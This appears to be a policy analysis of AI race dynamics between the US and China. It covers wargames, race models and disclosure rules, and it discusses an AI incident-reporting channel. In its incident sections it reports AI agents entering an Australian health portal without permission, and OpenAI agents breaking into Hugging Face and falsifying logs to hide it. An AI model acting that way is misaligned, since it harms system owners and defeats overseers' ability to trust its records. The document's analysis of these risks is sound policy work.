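Secrecy did not protect leads very well. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Deception was also common, even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Companies told governments they took safety seriously but often neglected it internally.

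Races in the games often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar behaviour, but the prospect of force had not prevented the race. After running the games, the facilitators were considerably more worried that fears about AI could lead to direct military conflict. They also found that good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

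These results help identify possible problems but are weak evidence of how likely those problems are. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' open-ended moves and then wrote up what they remembered. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. The facilitators also exchanged lessons along the way, so their recollections are not independent.

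At least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge of the field or training for it, but many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. Of the games played in person, 21 were in Britain, 7 were in the United States, and none were in China, so the portrayals of Chinese leaders mostly reflected foreigners' ideas of them. Secret moves were always allowed, so the games cannot show whether the same players would have behaved better if they had seen everything.

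### The German atomic bomb

The Allies' wartime fear of a German atomic bomb is a hard case for anyone who objects to assuming the worst, because many people still think the Allies were right to act on that fear even though it was mistaken.

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had first-rate physicists and access to uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, explained in a memorandum how a bomb might work. They had no information that Germany was building one, but thought it might be, since the underlying physics was public. They reasoned that the best protection was to have a similar bomb. This was worst-case planning, because they recommended preparing for a German bomb that they described only as a possibility.

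By 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would not come soon enough to affect the war. German scientists continued with a small research programme and never got a reactor working. The Americans spent about $2 billion on their own bomb, less than 1% of what they spent on the war. If a German bomb would have done them as much damage as the entire war effort cost, even a 1% chance of one justified the expense.

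The Allies also had little to fear from provoking Germany, since they were already at war with it and kept the project secret. In the decision rule for preparing under uncertainty, the harm from the rival's reaction was therefore close to zero. It would be higher for a peacetime project to beat China to superintelligence.

The Allies also tried sabotage. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. A year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of the remaining supply, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. The attacks were meant to stop a German bomb project that did not exist. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so acting on this mistake could not start a war, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could.

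The justification for the bomb project weakened as the war went on. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. In November an American scientific intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that supported this. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year, but almost nobody followed him. The project had acquired other purposes, and in August 1945 the United States used its bombs against Japan.

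Fear of Germany thus justified starting the project but not, by itself, continuing it. Germany did not respond to the American project, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal from it through spies and tested its own bomb in 1949. A government that prepares for one rival should also consider what other rivals will learn from its preparations.

### Conflicting worst cases

With AI, planning for the worst case does not clearly favor one policy. Besides the dangers of losing to a rival or starting a war, Rendall and colleagues warn of a third, that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI. Racing would leave less time to make the systems safe and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

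Someone who considers only the risk of Chinese domination will want to race, while someone who considers only the risk of losing control of AI will want to stop. Choosing between racing and stopping requires estimating how likely each outcome is under either policy, even if both outcomes would be catastrophic. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose racing reduces the chance of domination from 10% to 5% and raises the chance of losing control from 5% to 12%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, racing raises the total risk from 15% to 17%. If racing raised the chance of losing control only to 8%, the total would fall to 13%.

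Some scholars think superintelligence is too poorly defined to plan for. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to set the probability at zero, but it doesn't help in deciding how high to set it.

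Beliefs about technical progress matter as much as beliefs about China. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared AI in 2018 to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. If he is right, an eight-month lead has some value, but armies and companies will still need years to learn to use the AI they have. If recursive self-improvement can begin suddenly, the same lead could be decisive. Officials who agree on the facts about Chinese models might therefore still disagree about whether to race.

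In 2026, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman proposed a form of worst-case planning. Their essay, which Kritik Bakis reprinted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes eight possible worlds and warns against betting everything on one of them. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site run by a Mexican university, they want officials to choose a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous alternatives.

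Another objection is that racing out of fear creates the danger it is meant to prevent. An early version in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb. America's monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even.

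Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would be safer because the United States could use part of it to slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the United States would use its lead for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. If the United States feared losing the race, it would also find it hard to know when its lead was large enough to slow down. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington about this, and none could answer clearly.

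Whether racing is self-defeating for the United States depends on what China would do if the United States did not race. Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, doubt that China is racing now and fear that American talk of a race could change that. They note that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has loosened some controls on chips. If China would race only in response to the United States, American restraint could prevent a race. If China would race anyway, restraint would give up part of the American lead for a smaller gain in safety. Joint research on AI safety is easier to justify, because it would help whichever country reached superintelligence first to keep control of it.

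## How disclosure changes rivals' behaviour

A government that cannot see a rival's AI projects may prepare for a threat that does not exist, or even attack a harmless project. More disclosure by developers and governments could help prevent these mistakes, but it also carries risks. Developers who learn how close their rivals are may take more risks to stay ahead, and inspections that reassure one government can also help it attack another.

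### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

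A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e = 1, the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. How much they know about capabilities changes how safely they work.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.

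If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they seldom win and so lose little by making their few wins more dangerous. Each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger of two teams wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can give up no more than its lead for safety and still be sure of winning. For example, a team that is 0.1 ahead and gives up more than 0.1 will lose to a rival that drops all precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster for three pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

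| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0% | 85% | 80% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public information makes the second pair safe, because the stronger team sees that it can take every precaution and still win, but it makes the first pair very dangerous. With these numbers, the leader is ahead by less than 1 in three quarters of pairs and has to give up some safety, so the average risk rises.

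The result depends on the values chosen. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50% if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if all capabilities are public, so once teams know their own capabilities, openness is safer than secrecy. The number of teams can matter more than whether they disclose. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases.

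Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the first column, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. By 2026 companies were constantly testing their own models, which put them in the second column. They cannot return to the first, so disclosure could only move them towards the third. Outsiders' tests of released models have already moved them part of the way. Those tests put leading American and Chinese developers months apart, which looks more like the first pair in the table than the second.

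### When luck decides the winner

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, a state with score k₁ beats a state with score k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the earlier model.

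When luck plays a larger part in who wins, states have less reason to cut corners on safety. A state gains little by giving up 0.1 of safety if that raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 52%, even when it knows its rival is level. Public information then does more good than harm, because it still lets states that are far apart see that the race isn't close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, secrecy is riskier when m is below 6 and openness is riskier when m is above 6.

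In that example, openness also adds little risk at the extreme. As m becomes very large, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues apply, and for these values they give a risk of 49.5% whether information is private or public. The later model therefore supports a narrower warning than the earlier one. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small advantages nearly settle the race, and even then the difference is sometimes small.

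It is hard to say whether AI is that kind of race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving one that already works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, they stopped publishing and governments spent more. AI companies that improve their models mainly by adding chips are in something like the later stage. If further progress needs new ideas, they may be nearer the earlier one.

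Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile gap. They suggest that Khrushchev might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing his real strength instead of bluffing. There is reason to doubt this, because the Americans kept building after they learned in 1961 that they were ahead. They had about 40 missiles then and more than 1,000 by 1965, although earlier orders explain some of the increase.

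Sputnik is a better example of how openness can spur rivals. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched its own satellite in October 1957. The United States then hurried to launch one, failing in December and reaching orbit in January 1958. Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation computer project also prompted rival programmes, although Japan had disclosed only a plan.

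Both models assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's carelessness matters too, and found that both states then invest less in safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better, because a company's AI system can break into other people's systems even if the company loses the race.

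People may also react to losing ground more strongly than the theory implies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports a study in which volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with the maximum risk varied. The main result was that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, a state that learns it is well behind might gamble instead of giving up. However, the volunteers had far less at stake than governments do, and no advisers to restrain them.

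### Agreements and hidden leads

Rivals that can make agreements can also use information to check that the other side is keeping its word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down, or "pace", their research. Each company's rivals see its progress only when it deploys a system, some time after building it. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a company can gain before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

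Suppose AI companies agree not to race, and that a company secretly breaking the agreement gains 3 units of benefit for each month it stays hidden but loses 12 when its rivals find out and abandon the agreement. Cheating then benefits the company if it can keep the secret for more than four months. Leading American companies have kept models in-house for months before release, so such an agreement could fail even if every company would prefer it to a race. Requiring companies to report internal models within a month would remove the incentive to cheat, provided the reports reached their rivals and the rivals believed them.

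### Inspections that also help an attacker

Reports are easier to believe if someone can check them, but states seldom agree to inspections, even when these could save both sides the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that it gives the monitoring state a military advantage.

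The first condition can be written, in a simplified form that counts future gains fully, as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal can offer a state for complying, G is what the state would gain from new weapons compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. If λ = 10%, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal holds only if τ is at least one in three.

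Suppose spies alone would detect cheating 20% of the time and inspectors would raise this to 50%, enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But inspectors also see where the guards stand and which buildings matter. Suppose the inspecting state values keeping the deal at 40, attacking a rival it hasn't inspected at 30, and attacking one it has inspected at 45. It will then attack once it has carried out inspections. The other state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

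Coe and Vaynman think this is why Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s. Iraq believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This reason adds to the two others, the cheater's dilemma and Saddam's bluff towards Iran. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France feared Germany and would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count using spies. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

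Large data centres, like warships, are expensive and hard to hide, so a limit on their number or size would need few inspectors. Limiting what happens inside them would need many more. These inspections would also be unusually risky, because someone with access to the computers that hold a model might copy it or learn the training method behind it, whereas an inspector cannot carry away a missile. A company that feared theft would have an honest reason to refuse inspection, but rival governments could not tell whether that was its real reason.

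### Who learns what under the new rules

In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies adopted several kinds of disclosure that stop short of foreign inspection. They were mostly meant to protect the public, so any reassurance they give a rival government is a side effect.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

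The European Union's AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the European market, whoever built it. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, and report serious incidents to its AI Office. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the law, the first report of an incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The other two measures are promises. Six American companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

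| Measure | Who learns | What and when | What a foreign government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public | Safety plans, and reports on new models at release | The same published documents |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries of internal risks, normally every three months | Nothing directly |
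| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Large models within two weeks of the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" | European officials learn about American and Chinese models; Beijing and Washington learn little |
| White House accord | Boards and auditors | How well a company's controls work | Little, unless auditors publish |
| Evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators | Models and safeguards before release | Depends on who the evaluators are and what they may say |

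Beijing probably gains most from SB 53's public documents. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a Chinese analyst has slightly more reason to believe the documents than to believe an advertisement. But companies may remove details to protect trade secrets or national security, and the analyst would most want those details. Washington gains almost nothing in return, because by the autumn of 2026 no released Chinese model had reached the law's threshold.

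The European threshold is ten times lower, and the largest Chinese models exceed it. But it would have missed DeepSeek V3, which used about a third of that much computing power, unless the Commission had singled it out. The Act does not cover systems that a state builds only for its military or security services, so it leaves out the projects that rival governments fear most.

Evaluators inside a company could learn how far its hidden models are ahead of its released ones, but their findings would influence people abroad only if those people trusted them. If the evaluators are all American, Chinese officials may see them much as Chinese developers see CAISI's testers. UK AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview are a partial precedent. They gave Beijing a second opinion on a model that Anthropic had withheld, although that opinion came from an American ally.

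None of the four measures requires anyone to tell a foreign government that an AI system has broken into its computers.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, got into an Australian government data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

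Suppose Australian investigators had found the intruder themselves in July. They would have seen someone get into a government health system without permission and demand no money. Suppose that, before looking at the details, they put the chance that an intruder was a criminal at 60%, a foreign state at 38% and a stray AI agent at 2%. If a criminal would behave this way 10% of the time, and a state or an agent 50% of the time, the probability of a foreign state rises to 73% and that of a stray agent only to 4%.

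Signs of a cover-up would have made things worse. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, they falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Investigators normally take falsified logs as a sign of a human intruder who knows he is doing wrong. Such logs also make it harder for a company to prove its innocence, because its own records are part of the evidence.

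A notice that an AI agent has escaped can reverse the victim's estimate of whether an intrusion was an accident, but only if it comes early. Suppose a company whose agent had escaped would have an 80% chance of reporting it before the victim noticed, and a spying government would have a 2% chance of inventing such a report. An unprompted notice would then raise the probability of a stray agent from 4% to 68%. If the victim makes a public accusation first, nearly every innocent company will call the intrusion an accident, but so will many guilty governments. If the chance of this is 90% for an innocent company and 30% for a guilty government, the explanation would raise the probability only to 14%.

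Nobody could have given that notice in July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. If Australia had asked Washington, American officials could have checked with their agencies and replied honestly that the United States was not responsible, but they would have given the same answer if they had been lying. A reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so better monitoring of agents inside companies would have shortened the delay more than any hotline.

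The existing laws would not have filled the gap. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a breach of a data portal may cause none of these. Any report would also have gone to Californian officials. Under the EU's code, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but to the AI Office.

Australia is a close ally of the United States and had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China has much more. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Three days after Australia learned of the breach, China's minister of state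 security named two American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, his officials could easily have explained the breach as a deliberate American attack.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held the dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and said the next exchange would take place by or in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence,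 where the Chinese wrote "AI".

Neither statement defines an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought the likely trigger was an agent that gets into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

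The Medicare breach would count under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would cover more of the intrusions that look like spying, which are the easiest to misread. It would also produce more messages, some about events the other side would never have noticed. The other side would learn something from each message about where its defences are weak and what the sender's systems can do.

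Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the reports. The US government cannot warn China about an incident that an American company has not reported to it. He also thought that whether the channel survived a period of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

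Chinese commentators raised similar points. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. It said nobody can learn how these risks develop without a record of cases, which can't be built without notifications. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could try out cooperation before the federal government did. California already collects incident reports under SB 53, but foreign policy is a federal responsibility.

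Bessent described the channel more fully on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Donald Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these were or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the separate exchange between officials for 27 November, and on 24 November a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described it as due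 that month. It is unclear whether the officials met. By the beginning of December, the two governments had agreed on a plan for the channel, but neither was publicly known to have used it.

Even a working channel would produce modest results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

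### Capabilities, incidents and intentions

The talks mixed three subjects, and a government takes a different risk when it discloses each of them.

Intentions are the easiest thing for a government to disclose. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He mentioned no way of checking this. Either country could make the promise without revealing any of its systems, so a government that meant to break it would have made it just as readily. The promise therefore gives the other side little evidence, though it may still help officers in both armies who want to keep humans in control, because they can now cite their own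 president.

A government's actions can be more informative than the promises it makes at the same time. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with the competition over chips. A Chinese official who thinks Washington wants to contain China will probably learn more from the chip rules than from the promise.

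Disclosing a capability gives stronger evidence, because a developer can demonstrate what a model does and others can sometimes check. It also gives rivals the most useful information. They learn from a demonstration what is possible and how close they are, and a description of the training method may help them catch up. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave rivals some of this information, even though the company held back the model itself.

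A developer can reduce these drawbacks by choosing what to reveal. An independent tester can publish a model's scores without its weights, and a company can report how much computing power it used without explaining its methods. Such figures would limit the worst case a rival could reasonably imagine. They would also show when the race was close, which is dangerous if Armstrong and colleagues are right about how much closeness matters. A government that accepts their model would want to disclose large gaps and hide small ones, but rivals would soon learn to read silence as a sign of a small gap.

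Incident reports reveal less about who is ahead. To judge the Medicare breach, Australia needed to know when the agent entered, which addresses it used, what it took and what task it had been given, but not the model's weights or benchmark scores. Some details are still sensitive, since describing how the agent got in could help someone repeat the attack, and a report may reveal that a company has an unreleased model. A government could send such details only to the victim's technical staff and publish a shorter account once the vulnerability was fixed.

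The receiving government can also check an incident report against its own logs, which it cannot do with a promise about future wars. This makes incident reports a natural starting point for two suspicious governments. If Beijing receives ten notices and all ten match what its own investigators saw, it has some reason to believe the eleventh. But a government could report its accidents honestly for years and still leave out its deliberate attacks, so the ten accurate notices would be weaker evidence that an unreported intrusion was an accident.

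Shared testing methods, which Bessent also expected to discuss, fall between incidents and capabilities. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same test for dangerous hacking skills, each side could interpret the scores the other published without exchanging models or admitting inspectors. Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common test would be part of any answer. The main security risk is that a good hacking test would show attackers which skills to train. The two sides could limit this risk by sharing the method and scoring rules but keeping their own questions secret, though neither could then be sure that the other's questions were as hard as its own.
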